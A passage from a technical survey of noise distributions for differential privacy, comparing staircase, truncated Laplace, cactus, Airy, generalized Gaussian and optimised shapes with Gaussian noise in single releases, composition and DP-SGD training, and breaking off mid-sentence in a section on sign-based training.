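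Geng and Viswanath first show that the noise need not depend on the true value. If it does, averaging many shifted copies of the scheme removes the dependence without weakening privacy or increasing the worst-case loss. This step needs a technical condition that they expect to be unnecessary. They then approximate any distribution by one that is constant on short intervals, and show that the best such density never increases with distance from zero and falls by a factor of exactly e^ε over each unit of distance. This leaves only the shape within one unit to determine, and the best shape there has just two heights.

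Staircase noise has a mean absolute value of e^(ε/2)/(e^ε − 1). At ε = 5 this is 0.083, compared with 0.2 for Laplace noise, and at ε = 0.1 it is 9.996, compared with 10. For small ε, the reduction relative to Laplace noise is a fraction of about ε²/24.

This makes the staircase nearly useless for DP-SGD, where each step uses a very small ε. At ε = 0.24 per step, as in the 100-step example above, it would reduce the noise by about 0.24%. Sampling helps a little, because it lowers each step's privacy loss enough to allow noise set for ε = 1 within the batch, where the staircase reduces the noise by 4%. The reduction would be far larger at ε = 5, but even with sampling at q = 0.01, the privacy loss per step would be too high for a run of thousands of steps.

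### Allowing a small δ

At the opposite extreme, ε is zero and δ is positive, so the probability of any event may change by at most δ. In *Optimal Noise-Adding Mechanism in Additive Differential Privacy*, Geng, Ding and colleagues (2019) found the best noise for this case among symmetric distributions in which larger noise is never more likely than smaller noise. For δ up to ½, it is uniform between −1/(2δ) and 1/(2δ), with a mean absolute value of 1/(4δ). Its density is δ, so a shift of 1 moves exactly δ of the probability outside the original range. For larger δ, the best noise is exactly zero with positive probability.

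They report that Gaussian noise has twice the mean absolute value and three times the mean square of this optimum. Both ratios are too high because the calculation uses σ = 1/(2δ) and takes σ itself as the Gaussian's mean absolute value. The exact condition of Balle and Wang gives σ ≈ 0.40/δ for small δ, which makes the ratios about 1.3 and 1.9.

Truncated Laplace noise connects the two extremes. Geng, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy and Utility Tradeoff in Approximate Differential Privacy*, keep the Laplace shape between −A and A and cut off everything beyond, with

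A = (1/ε) · log(1 + (e^ε − 1)/(2δ)).

Inside the range, the density falls by a factor of e^ε for each unit away from zero. The outermost unit on each side has probability δ, and a shift of 1 can move an output out of the range only if the output starts in that unit. As δ goes to zero, the noise becomes ordinary Laplace noise, and as ε goes to zero, it becomes the uniform noise above. Geng and colleagues also derived lower bounds on the noise that any distribution needs, and proved that truncated Laplace noise approaches them in several high-privacy limits.

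The table gives the mean absolute noise at δ = 10⁻⁵, calculated from these formulas and from the exact Gaussian condition.

| ε | Gaussian, exactly calibrated | Truncated Laplace | Staircase (δ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24.5 | 9.98 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 2.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 1.59 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The staircase distribution adds 59% less noise than the Gaussian at ε = 0.1 and 88% less at ε = 5, even though it doesn't use δ. A δ of 10⁻⁵ allows very little reduction in noise. Truncating Laplace noise lowers its mean absolute value by 0.16% at ε = 0.1, and by less at larger ε.

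The Gaussian does badly because it protects most outputs far more than the guarantee requires. At ε = 1, it needs σ = 3.73. The privacy loss then averages 0.036 and exceeds 1 in only about one output in 6,000. For a single release, a low average loss does not help satisfy the (ε, δ) guarantee.

### Searching over all distributions

When ε and δ are both positive, nobody has a formula for the best noise. Selvi, Liu and Wiesemann (2023), in *Differential Privacy via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compute it numerically. Their problem is to choose the distribution of the noise Z that

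minimises E[cost(Z)], subject to Pr[Z ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Z + t ∈ S] + δ for every set S and every |t| ≤ 1.

The expected loss and the constraints are linear in the probabilities, but there are infinitely many probabilities and constraints. Selvi and colleagues reduce the problem to an ordinary linear program by dividing a bounded range into short bins and keeping the density constant within each. The solution is a usable noise distribution. A second linear program, built from the dual problem, gives a lower bound on the expected loss of any noise that meets the constraints. The two values converge as the bins get narrower and the range gets wider.

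The finite program still has far too many constraints, because S can be any combination of bins. The algorithm therefore starts without privacy constraints, solves the problem, adds the constraint that the solution violates most, and repeats. The worst set S for a given shift is easy to find because it contains exactly the bins whose probability is more than e^ε times what it would be after the shift. Across 100 combinations of ε and δ, the final upper and lower costs differed by less than 1%.

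The optimal density tends to have a peak at every multiple of the sensitivity, each lower than the last by a factor of about e^ε, so it does not always decrease steadily away from zero. Selvi and colleagues confirmed that requiring a steady decrease can make the noise strictly worse.

In the paper's example, someone publishes the average salary of 194 researchers at ε = 1 and δ = 0.2. The optimal noise has a standard deviation of 258 rupees, compared with 273 for truncated Laplace noise and 301 for the exactly calibrated Gaussian. This is a 14% reduction from the Gaussian, but a δ of 0.2 is far too high for real use.

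In machine learning tests at ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, the optimal noise lowered the test error of naive Bayes, a simple classifier built from counts and averages, on all 13 datasets. The reduction was 0.06 to 4.9 percentage points compared with the exact Gaussian. For logistic regression trained over 100 rounds of noisy updates, which is closer to DP-SGD, the improvement was below 0.1 points on 8 of 14 datasets.

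In *Mind the Gap*, Liu, Selvi and Wiesemann (2026) imitate the peaks with a mixture of Gaussians that is easier to handle. The noise is the sum of a random whole number k, drawn with probability proportional to e^(−ε|k|), and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. A binary search finds the smallest σ that passes a privacy check on a grid of shifts. At δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε = 0.25, they report that the mixture has 4% less mean absolute noise than the exact Gaussian, but the best existing noise is 61% smaller than the mixture. At the same δ and ε = 1, the mixture has 68% less than the exact Gaussian but only matches the staircase.

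At larger ε, the reported gains are too big to be right for a real-valued quantity. At ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the reported reduction from the Gaussian is 95%, which implies mean absolute noise of 0.038, less than half that of the staircase. A mixture with that little noise has σ ≈ 0.03, so a record that shifts the number by 0.5 would move the central peak by 16 standard deviations, and an attacker would recognise it almost every time. Such a small σ could work only for quantities like counts, which a record changes by exactly 1 or not at all. To keep the density ratio within e⁵ for every shift up to 1, σ has to be about 0.23. This gives mean absolute noise of about 0.20, which is 72% below the Gaussian's but no better than Laplace noise.

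*Scale Analysis and Shape Selection for the Generalized Gaussian Mechanism* (Zhang, Ould Haye and Yiqiang Q., 2026) searches only within the family of densities proportional to e^(−|x/b|^p), which gives Laplace noise at p = 1 and Gaussian noise at p = 2. Choosing p to suit ε, δ and the sensitivity reduced the variance of each coordinate by 5% to 20% in various cases.

### Noise that is smallest by every measure

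All these optima depend on the chosen ε, δ and measure of error. Awan and Ramasethu (2023), in *Optimizing Noise for f-Differential Privacy via Anti-Concentration and Stochastic Dominance*, set more demanding criteria for both privacy and error. In f-differential privacy, the guarantee is a curve f that gives, for each rate of false alarms an attacker accepts, the minimum rate at which the attacker misses the record. An (ε, δ) guarantee corresponds to one such curve, made of straight line segments.

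One noise is stochastically smaller than another if, for every distance r, it is at least as likely to land within r of zero. This is called stochastic dominance. The smaller noise has an expected error at least as low under every measure of error that grows with the size of the noise, so the comparison holds for both absolute and squared error.

Privacy limits how concentrated the noise can be around zero. Suppose a record shifts the number by 1, and an attacker guesses whether the record is present by checking which side of the midpoint between the two possible values the output falls on. The guess is wrong only if the noise exceeds ½ in the wrong direction, so if the noise mostly stays within ½ of zero, the attacker is usually right. Let c be the error rate at the point on the curve f where false alarms and misses are equally common. Then the noise can lie within ½ of zero with probability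 at most 1 − 2c. For pure privacy at ε = 1, this limit is 46%. The probability is 39% for Laplace noise and 44% for the staircase.

"Canonical" noise distributions, which exactly match the curve f when the shift is 1, reach this limit and the corresponding limits at every multiple of ½. At other distances, another distribution may be more concentrated. For example, for pure privacy with ε above 2, Laplace noise is more likely than canonical noise to fall within ¼ of zero.

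For some privacy guarantees, one noise distribution minimizes the probability of an error larger than t, for every t. Awan and Ramasethu prove this for canonical noise whose log-density is concave, as it is for the Gaussian, Laplace and uniform distributions. Their theorem applies when the guarantee specifies a separate curve for each size of shift. If every shift must be at least as hard to detect as it is under Gaussian noise with a given σ, then no additive noise is stochastically smaller than that Gaussian. The same holds for Laplace noise. The staircase can beat Laplace noise at the same ε only because pure ε-privacy is a weaker requirement than the Laplace curves.

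The theorem is relevant to training because the combined curve of many releases approaches a Gaussian curve under mild conditions. But this can happen even when the noise in each step isn't Gaussian, so the theorem does not prove that Gaussian noise is best for DP-SGD.

### From one number to a training run

The Gaussian's low average privacy loss becomes an advantage over many releases. When the noise has a standard deviation of 3.73, the average privacy loss per release is 0.036 for Gaussian noise and 0.064 for Laplace noise. Researchers have therefore optimised other distributions for many releases, as *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) describes.

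Truncated noise can also produce an output that would be impossible without the record, which proves that the record was there. This makes the Rényi divergence infinite, so the moments accountant gives no guarantee. One can add up the δ values instead, but a total δ of 10⁻⁵ over 10,000 steps at sampling rate q = 0.01 allows each step a δ of only 10⁻⁷ before accounting for sampling. At ε = 1, this puts the cut-off at 16 times the sensitivity, and the noise is practically ordinary Laplace noise.

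The Gaussian mixture composes well. Liu and colleagues prove the same bound for it over many releases as for a plain Gaussian with the same σ. But the mixture has a larger variance because it adds the random whole number to the Gaussian noise, so this bound is no reason to prefer it.

Sampling can reverse the ranking of two distributions. When the sampling rate q is small, the privacy loss each step adds over a long run is roughly proportional to q² times a factor that depends on the noise. For Gaussian noise this factor is e^(1/σ²) − 1, which also appears in Ertan and van Dijk's formula. For Laplace noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, it is (2e^ε + e^(−2ε))/3 − 1. When both have a standard deviation of 4, the factor is 0.065 for Gaussian noise and 0.114 for Laplace noise. At a standard deviation of 0.6, it is 15.1 for Gaussian noise and 6.0 for Laplace noise, because the Laplace privacy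 loss has an upper limit.

This advantage applies to one number that shifts by the full sensitivity, but a gradient has many coordinates. Geng and Viswanath extend the staircase to d numbers by adding independent noise to each with a budget of ε/d. With a billion coordinates, that budget is so small that staircase and Laplace noise are practically identical. Flipped Huber noise, which has a Laplace-like centre and Gaussian tails, is close to optimal in many dimensions, but Liu and colleagues note that it does not beat truncated Laplace noise for a single number. Nobody knows whether the best noise in higher dimensions has one peak or several.

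## Noise shapes found by numerical optimisation for repeated releases

Over many releases, the average privacy loss matters more than the largest loss in any single release. The staircase limits the largest loss, so it is no longer the best noise. In *Cactus Mechanisms*, Alghamdi, Asoodeh and colleagues (2022) searched for the noise with the smallest average loss. Their method chooses the height of the density separately at more than a thousand points, rather than tuning the parameters of a known family such as the Gaussian.

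### The cactus

Suppose k releases use the same noise. By the law of large numbers, the total privacy loss divided by k approaches the average loss of one release. For a noise density p and a shift a, this average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence

D(p ‖ p_a) = ∫ p(x) · log( p(x) / p(x − a) ) dx,

where p_a is the density shifted by a. It equals the limit of the Rényi divergence as α approaches 1. The best noise for a very long series of releases with sensitivity s therefore solves

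minimise over p the largest D(p ‖ p_a) for |a| ≤ s, subject to E[cost(Z)] ≤ a fixed limit.

Alghamdi and colleagues first show that the noise need not depend on the true value, by averaging over shifts as Geng and Viswanath did for a single release. The problem still has infinitely many unknowns, because p is a function, and the solution has no known formula. They therefore set s = 1 and divide the line into bins of width 1/m, with a density that is symmetric around zero and constant within each bin. They optimise the probability of every bin out to some distance, and beyond it each bin has a fixed fraction r of the probability of the bin before. These geometric tails let a finite list of numbers describe noise that can be arbitrarily large.

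There are also infinitely many shifts to check. The divergence at a shift between two whole numbers of bins is a weighted average of the divergences at those two shifts, so the program has to check only whole-bin shifts from 1 to m. This leaves a finite convex problem that a standard solver can handle. Alghamdi and colleagues prove that its solutions come arbitrarily close to the true optimum as the bins get narrower and the range gets wider.

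One numerically optimised "cactus" distribution has a mean square of 0.25. It uses 200 bins per unit, each with its own probability out to a distance of 8. The density has a row of spikes on a logarithmic scale, which gave the cactus its name.

### Why the Gaussian is not optimal at a fixed sensitivity

The Gaussian has the lowest Fisher information for its variance, so it hides a very small shift better than any other noise. Here, though, it has to hide a shift of s. Take Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and move a tiny amount of probability to the points x and −x. Per unit of probability moved, the KL divergence at shift s changes by

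a constant − e^(−s²/(2σ²)) · cosh(sx/σ²),

where cosh(u) is the average of e^u and e^(−u). The same move changes the variance by x² minus a constant. If the Gaussian were optimal under a limit on variance, these two effects would have to balance at every x, so the first would have to be a quadratic function of x. But cosh grows much faster than any quadratic. Adding a little probability far from zero therefore lowers the divergence by more than its variance is worth, and one can pay for it by concentrating the rest of the noise closer to zero.

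The Gaussian also protects smaller shifts more than necessary. Its KL divergence at shift a is a²/(2σ²), so a shift of half the sensitivity gives a quarter of the maximum divergence. The privacy guarantee depends only on the worst shift, so the noise can concentrate probability in spikes until some smaller shift is as easy to detect as the largest. Selvi and colleagues found similar peaks in the optimal noise for a single release under (ε, δ)-privacy.

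The size of the gain depends on the ratio s/σ. For small u, cosh(u) is close to the quadratic 1 + u²/2, so the Gaussian almost satisfies the condition. At a distance of 2σ from zero with s = 1, cosh is 27.3 and the quadratic is 9 when σ = 0.5, but the two agree to within 0.02% when σ = 8. The calculations of Alghamdi and colleagues show the same pattern. The cactus has a lower KL divergence than the Gaussian at every σ they tried, but the two curves are hard to tell apart at the larger values.

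This limits the use of the cactus, because a long series of releases requires a large σ. If the noise stays the same size, the total loss grows in proportion to k. At σ = 0.5 the Gaussian's average loss is 2 per release, so a hundred releases total about 200, which is no protection. The earlier example of 100 full-batch steps at ε = 2 needed σ = 20, where the cactus and the Gaussian are practically the same.

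Alghamdi and colleagues also tested the cactus in DP-SGD by replacing the Gaussian noise in a tutorial program with cactus noise of the same variance. The program trains a small network on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. With batches of 250 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the cactus allowed more training steps than the Gaussian for the same ε, so the network reached a higher accuracy. They had not optimised the cactus for sampled batches.

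The trial is weak evidence for two reasons. First, the cactus beat the Gaussian at a standard deviation of √0.1, or about 0.32 times the sensitivity, where the Gaussian should not be used. Sander and colleagues found no meaningful guarantee for Gaussian noise below about 0.5, and Ertan and van Dijk's threshold for an epoch of 240 steps is 0.30. Second, the privacy calculation covers a single number that shifts by 1, and *Cactus Mechanisms* does not explain why it should also cover a gradient with thousands of coordinates.

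### Very small sensitivity

When the sensitivity is tiny compared with the noise, the problem has an exact solution. Alghamdi, Asoodeh and colleagues, in *Schrödinger Mechanisms* (2023), start from the fact that for a small shift a,

D(p ‖ p_a) ≈ (a²/2) · I(p), with I(p) = ∫ p′(x)² / p(x) dx,

where I(p) is the Fisher information of the noise. The search for the smallest worst-case divergence becomes a search for the smallest I(p).

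Write the density as a square, p = y². Then I(p) = 4∫ y′(x)² dx, and minimising this under the limit on cost gives the equation

y″(x) = (θ · cost(x) − E) · y(x),

with constants θ and E that make the total probability 1 and meet the cost limit. This is the Schrödinger equation for a particle in an energy well whose shape is the cost function. The best noise density is the square of the particle's lowest-energy state. For squared cost the well is that of a harmonic oscillator, whose lowest state is a Gaussian curve, so the best noise is Gaussian. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* gives this result as the reason why Gaussian noise often works well in practice.

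When the limit is on the noise's mean absolute value, the solution comes from the Airy function. The tails of Airy noise fall off roughly like e^(−|x|^1.5), up to constants, so they are lighter than Laplace tails and heavier than Gaussian ones. Alghamdi and colleagues compared Airy and Laplace noise, both with mean absolute value 2, at s = 1, q = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁸. Airy noise gave a lower ε for every number of releases from 1 to 2,000, and the difference grew with the number of releases.

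Laplace noise is a weak baseline over so many releases, however. For noise with a mean absolute value of 1, the Fisher information is 1 for Laplace, 0.637 for Gaussian and 0.627 for Airy noise. The Airy figure is only 1.6% lower than the Gaussian one, which allows a mean absolute value about 0.8% lower at the same privacy. In this limit, the Gaussian is close to the best choice even when distortion is measured as absolute error.

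### One search for any number of releases

Gilani and colleagues designed noise for cases between a single release, which suits the staircase, and an endless series of releases, which suits the cactus. For a given order α, they minimise the Rényi divergence D_α at the worst shift instead of the KL divergence.

The Rényi divergence is the logarithm of an integral, divided by α − 1. Since the logarithm preserves order, one can minimise the integral itself:

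minimise over p the largest ∫ p(x)^α · p(x − t)^(1−α) dx for |t| ≤ s.

The function u^α · v^(1−α) is jointly convex in u and v when α is above 1. The integral is therefore convex in p, and so is its maximum over all shifts. The cost limit is linear in p, so the whole problem is convex. Every local minimum is then a global minimum, and a descent method ends at the best noise.

Gilani and colleagues make the problem finite by using the same kind of density as the cactus, constant on short bins and with geometric tails. The integral becomes a sum over bins, which they minimise by preconditioned gradient descent. This method rescales the gradient before each step, which helps here because the probabilities of bins near zero and bins far out in the tails differ greatly in size.

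The best α depends on the number of releases and the noise, and the best noise depends on α, so the method chooses α automatically for the given k and δ. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation 8, ten releases, s = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is lowest at α ≈ 14. The average total loss here is only 0.08. Almost all of the budget comes from random variation around that average, so an α close to 1 would be a poor choice.

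Both earlier shapes are limits of this family: the staircase as α grows without bound, and the cactus as α approaches 1.

For ten releases with the settings just described, the five distributions compare as follows. All have a standard deviation of 8.

| Noise | ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|
| Optimised for ten releases | 1.62 |
| Gaussian | 1.74 |
| Cactus | 1.74 |
| Laplace | 1.76 |
| Staircase | 1.76 |

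The cactus matches the Gaussian because the noise is eight times as large as the sensitivity. Laplace noise gains almost nothing from the permitted δ, since adding up its ten pure guarantees already gives ε = 1.77 with δ = 0. A Gaussian would need a standard deviation of about 8.6 to reach ε = 1.62, so the better shape reduces the noise by 6% to 7%.

With these settings, Gaussian and Laplace noise are equally good at about ten releases. For five releases, Laplace noise gives ε = 0.88 and the Gaussian about 1.2. For forty, the Gaussian gives about 3.75 and Laplace noise is clearly worse, because its average loss per release is nearly twice the Gaussian's. The optimised shape can help most where neither standard choice fits well. For 10 to 40 releases, Gilani and colleagues found that their noise gave a lower ε than Gaussian or Laplace noise of the same variance.

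The same method works for noise added to counts, which must stay whole numbers. Each integer noise value then has its own probability, and all shifts are whole numbers. Here too, the optimised noise did better than the discrete versions of Gaussian and Laplace noise.

What happens over more releases depends on what stays fixed. If the noise keeps its size, the best α falls towards 1 and ε grows without limit. If instead the noise grows so that the budget stays the same, the best α for the Gaussian remains about 14. But each release then shifts the noise by a smaller fraction of its standard deviation, and for small shifts

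D_α ≈ α · (s²/2) · I(p).

The order α now appears only as a multiplying factor, so the same noise is best for every α. Under squared cost, that noise is the Gaussian. The approximation holds only when α·s/σ is well below 1. In the ten-release example it is about 1.8, so another shape can beat the Gaussian. With 1,000 releases on the same budget, σ would be 80 and α·s/σ would be 0.18, so most of the gain would disappear.

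### Learning truncated noise by gradient descent

In *Learning Numeric Optimal Differentially Private Truncated Additive Mechanisms*, Sommer, Abfalterer and colleagues (2021) used ordinary machine-learning software to search for noise shapes, four years before Gilani and colleagues. They wanted noise with a hard upper limit, for uses such as adding random delays to messages, where an unlimited delay is unacceptable. They also applied their search to the noisy steps of DP-SGD.

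The ordinary moments accountant cannot handle truncated noise, so Sommer and colleagues extend it to track separately the probability ω that a release produces an output possible only when a particular record is in the data. Over k releases, the probability of at least one such output is 1 − (1 − ω)^k. They add this probability in full to δ and apply the usual calculation to the remaining outputs.

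The algorithm fixes ε, usually at 0.3, and works as follows:

1. Build one half of the density as a sum of 10,000 smooth steps, whose heights and positions are adjustable. Mirror it to get the other half. The density then always falls away from zero.
2. Evaluate the density at 60,000 points between −500 and 500, for a sensitivity of 1.
3. Compute an upper bound on δ after k releases.
4. Add the size of the noise (its mean absolute value or its standard deviation), multiplied by a weight w.
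5. Adjust the steps by gradient descent to lower the sum, and repeat for 15,000 to 100,000 rounds.

With a constant weight w, the noise often collapsed into a single spike at zero. Such noise causes almost no distortion, but its δ is close to 1. Sommer and colleagues avoided most of these failures by halving w every 2,500 rounds, so that privacy counted more as the search went on.

For a single release with absolute cost, the search found a truncated staircase whose δ differed by less than 1% from that of the exact staircase truncated in the same way. Another model, which allowed the density to rise again, produced "pointy towers" with slightly smaller noise on average (1.879 compared with 1.884). These towers protect only quantities that a record changes by exactly 1 or not at all.

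Sommer and colleagues also argue that the optimal noise always has a density that falls steadily away from zero. The results of Selvi and colleagues and the spikes in the cactus distribution contradict this. Restricting the search to steadily falling densities is still convenient, because Sommer and colleagues prove that the largest shift is then the worst for privacy, so the program has to check only that shift.

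As the number of releases grew, the learned noise came to resemble a truncated Gaussian. Under squared cost and 128 releases, the KL divergence between the two was below 10⁻⁴. When the search used the extended moments accountant, the learned noise beat the truncated Gaussian in some cases, usually by less than 4%. The gains were larger at 8 and 16 releases, close to the ten releases at which Gilani and colleagues later found their 7% gain. When the search used a tighter numerical accountant, the learned noise was always slightly worse than the truncated Gaussian. The model can closely approximate a truncated Gaussian, so these searches did not find the optimum.

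For DP-SGD, Sommer and colleagues changed the pair of distributions that the attacker must tell apart. One is the noise p, and the other is a mixture of p with weight 1 − q and p shifted by C with weight q, where q = 0.1 and C = 1. They assumed without a full proof that the largest shift is the worst here as well. The learned densities no longer looked Gaussian, and several had long plateaus away from the centre. They suspect that the search would have set the probability there to zero if their model had allowed it.

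All the densities with plateaus gave larger noise than a truncated Gaussian with the same δ, and cutting off the noise where the plateau began did not help. Only the noise learned with the extended moments accountant for 16 to 128 releases, which had no plateaus, was smaller than the truncated Gaussian noise. The comparison covers only the size of the noise, and the main experiments did not train a model with this noise.

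The search was also too computationally demanding for long runs. On eight A100 graphics processors with a terabyte of main memory, it could handle at most 128 releases with the tighter accountant and 1,024 with the moments accountant, while a typical training run has thousands of steps.

The method that Sommer and colleagues suggest for adding this noise to a gradient has a more basic problem, which is that it adds too little. They propose to draw a random direction in d dimensions and multiply it by a length drawn from the learned one-dimensional density, and they leave the proof for future work. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate has a length of about σ√d, but a length drawn from a one-dimensional density with the same standard deviation is only about σ. The noise along any one direction would therefore be √d times too small, a factor of 1,000 for a million parameters,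 and the privacy guarantee would fail.

### From tens of numbers to thousands of gradients

A gradient is a vector, and its coordinates cannot be treated as separate releases of one number, each with the full sensitivity. If each coordinate gets independent noise, the KL divergences of the coordinates add up. Suppose one record's influence of length C spreads evenly, so that each of the d coordinates shifts by C/√d. Without sampling, the total is then

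d · D(p ‖ p shifted by C/√d) ≈ (C²/2) · I(p).

This puts even a single step in the small-shift limit, where the Gaussian has the lowest divergence for its variance.

Noise whose density has jumps does far worse, because its Fisher information is infinite. For shifts narrower than a bin, the divergence of a binned density grows in proportion to the shift rather than its square, so the total over d coordinates grows with √d. With 200 bins per unit, C = 1 and a billion coordinates, this total is about 160 times the total for a smooth density of the same outline. A cactus distribution calculated for a single number would therefore be a dangerous replacement for the Gaussian in a large model.

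Noise designed for vectors avoids this problem. Alghamdi, Asoodeh and colleagues prove in *Optimal Multidimensional Differentially Private Mechanisms in the Large-Composition Regime* (2023) that, when sensitivity is measured in the ℓ2 norm and the penalty on the noise depends only on its length, there is always an optimal noise distribution whose density depends only on distance from zero. The search then only has to find that one function. Independent noise in each coordinate is usually not optimal.

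They require this curve to fall steadily because the largest shift is then the worst case and the accounting stays manageable. The true optimum may not fall steadily. Melbourne, Diaz and Asoodeh (2026) prove in *Optimality of Staircase Mechanisms for Vector Queries under Differential Privacy* that, for a single release under pure privacy, the best curve is a staircase in every dimension.

In ten dimensions, with a noise variance of 0.25 per coordinate, a sampling rate of q = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the optimised noise of Alghamdi and colleagues gave a lower ε than the Gaussian. This test is closer to training than the others because it uses sampling and adds noise to a vector. But ten dimensions is very few, and the noise's standard deviation is again only half the sensitivity.

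Sampling also changes which divergence the search should minimise. When q is small, the loss per step depends on the noise through the factor used earlier to compare Gaussian and Laplace noise:

χ² = ∫ p(x − C)² / p(x) dx − 1.

This factor equals e^(D₂) − 1, where D₂ is the order-2 Rényi divergence, without sampling, between the noise and its shifted copy. The suitable noise for sampled training, within the family studied by Gilani and colleagues, is therefore the one for α = 2, whereas the cactus is optimal for a different measure.

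A short argument limits how much any shape can gain here. The shift moves the average of the noise by C, so C = ∫ x·(p(x − C) − p(x)) dx. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, C² is at most the variance of the noise times χ². In units of C, this means

χ² ≥ 1/σ²

for every distribution with standard deviation σ. The Gaussian has χ² = e^(1/σ²) − 1, which is only slightly higher when σ is large. The last column of the table gives the most that a better shape could cut the standard deviation without raising χ².

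| σ of the Gaussian | χ² of the Gaussian | Lowest possible χ² | Largest possible cut in σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0645 | 0.0625 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.284 | 0.25 | 6% |
| 1 | 1.72 | 1 | 24% |

The limit holds in any number of dimensions, with σ² as the average variance per coordinate, because a record can shift the sum along a direction in which the noise has no more than average variance. No distribution reaches the limit, so the real gains are smaller than it allows. For σ between 2 and 4, where Sander and colleagues found the best earlier image results, a new shape can therefore reduce the noise only slightly. Judging by the experiments of Ertan and van Dijk, cutting the noise by 6% would probably raise accuracy by less than one percentage point.

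At σ = 1 and below, the table shows more room for improvement, but χ² alone no longer determines the privacy budget. Near the privacy wall, the budget depends mostly on rare outputs with a large privacy loss. Noise that limits those losses could in principle help there, if its advantage remains when a record's influence spreads over many coordinates.

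## Generalized Gaussian, logistic and heavy-tailed noise tested in training

In *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian*, Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained several real models with a family of noise distributions and found none that beat the Gaussian.

### The generalized Gaussian in DP-SGD

The family is the generalized Gaussian, which Zhang and colleagues searched for the best noise for a single release. Its density is proportional to

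exp(−(|x|/σ)^β).

As before, β = 1 gives Laplace noise and β = 2 gives Gaussian noise. A larger β makes the centre flatter and the tails lighter. Here σ is a scale parameter, not the standard deviation.

Rinberg and colleagues modify DP-SGD by drawing the noise for each coordinate from the generalized Gaussian and clipping each gradient in the matching ℓ_β norm, (Σ|x_i|^β)^(1/β), instead of the ℓ2 norm.

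If a record shifts a single number by C and the noise takes the value x, the privacy loss is

(|x − C|^β − |x|^β) / σ^β.

They estimate the distribution of this loss by drawing millions of noise values, calculating the loss for each and building a histogram. A numerical accountant then uses this histogram in place of the exact distribution, with an adjustment for sampled batches.

A gradient has far more than one coordinate, and drawing millions of noise vectors with a million coordinates each is not feasible. The shortcut is to treat the whole shift as if it fell on one coordinate, which works only up to β = 2. Suppose instead that the shift spreads evenly over d coordinates. With an ℓ_β norm of C, each coordinate moves by C/d^(1/β), and the small-shift formula gives a total KL divergence of about

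d^(1 − 2/β) · (C²/2) · I(p).

At β = 2, the dimension cancels out. Spreading the shift across coordinates makes it harder to detect when β is below 2 and easier when β is above 2. For β below 2, the single-coordinate case therefore looks like the worst. At β = 4 with a million coordinates, the factor is 1,000. For this reason, Rinberg and colleagues tested only values of β from 1 to 2 in DP-SGD.

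Their stated privacy budgets are good estimates at best, because the accounting has two flaws. First, they argue that for β up to 2 the privacy loss has the same distribution however the shift is spread across coordinates, but this is true only at β = 2. Second, their bound on the sampling error is too loose to certify a budget. Even with ten million samples, one term adds at least 0.0006 to δ for a single step, while the experiments use δ = 10⁻⁶.

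The experiments cover two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers), as well as the Adult census table and IMDB film reviews. The image models were small convolutional networks trained on fixed, precomputed features, a design that had held the accuracy record for ε up to about 2.5. The census model was a two-layer network, and the review model was a recurrent network with about a million parameters. The other settings were tuned separately for each β, and every configuration was run three times, with standard deviations mostly below 0.3 points.

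On all four datasets, β = 2 did at least as well as every smaller value. The effect of β was weak, though more noticeable at small ε. The table gives CIFAR-10 test accuracy in percent.

| Noise | Accountant | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Rényi | 60.3 | 67.2 | 69.3 |
| Gaussian | Numerical | 63.5 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| Best β from 1 to 2 | Numerical, from samples | 63.7 | 67.7 | 69.4 |

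The best β was 2 at all three budgets, so the last two rows describe the same algorithm. The differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points between them come from chance and tuning. Their close results suggest that the sampled accountant is accurate enough at β = 2. Replacing the Rényi accountant gained about three points at ε = 1, far more than any change of β.

This is good evidence against generalized Gaussian noise with β below 2 as Rinberg and colleagues use it, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the noise's shape, because the clipping norm also changes with β. The CIFAR-10 network has about 500,000 parameters. If a gradient were spread evenly over all of them, its ℓ1 norm would be about 700 times its ℓ2 norm, and its ℓ1.5 norm about 9 times. Clipping at the same C would then leave far less of the gradient at β = 1 than at β = 2. The weak effect of β suggests that real gradients are much less evenly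 spread.

The experiments also don't settle whether β above 2 would help, although theory suggests it probably wouldn't. When a record's influence spreads over very many coordinates, independent noise of almost any smooth shape looks Gaussian to an attacker. For β below 2, Rinberg and colleagues suggest drawing the whole noise vector from one multivariate distribution. Earlier work found that this helps with Laplace noise in simpler private learning problems.

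### Noisy votes

Rinberg and colleagues ran a second test with PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles). PATE trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the private data, has them vote on labels for public examples, and adds noise to the vote counts. It then trains the final model on the labels with the highest noisy counts. Each record helps train only one teacher, so it can affect only one vote per example. The privacy calculation does not grow with the number of possible labels, so they could test β from 1 to 4.

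The experiments used existing votes from 250 teachers on 10,000 images each from MNIST and SVHN. For 20 values of β and 200 noise scales, the experiments drew noise 25 times per image, measured how often the winning label was correct, and compared settings with the same privacy budget. Accuracy was about the same for β from 1 to 2.5 and slightly lower above that. In simulated votes where the correct label had the most support, values of β near 2 were close to the best.

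The vote test is not very demanding. The largest noise scale was 7, compared with 250 votes, so noise of any shape would rarely change the result on an image where nearly all teachers agree. The shape can matter only for contested images. The comparison on real votes also does not measure the accuracy of a model trained on the resulting labels.

### Logistic noise for sign-based training

The sign-based variant of DP-SGD transmits only the sign of each noisy gradient coordinate. This takes one bit per coordinate, which helps when many computers train a model together. An attacker also sees only the signs, so the size of a noise value matters only if it changes the sign. The noise distribution therefore affects what the attacker sees only through the probability of a positive sign at each true value of the coordinate.

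Jang, Hwang and Yang (2024), in *Rethinking DP-SGD in Discrete Domain*, derive a noise for this case from the exponential mechanism. This standard method picks one option from a set at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with a score. Here the options are all possible patterns of signs, and the score measures how well a pattern matches the gradient. The probability of a pattern splits into one factor per coordinate. If g_i is a coordinate of the clipped sum, its sign comes out positive with probability

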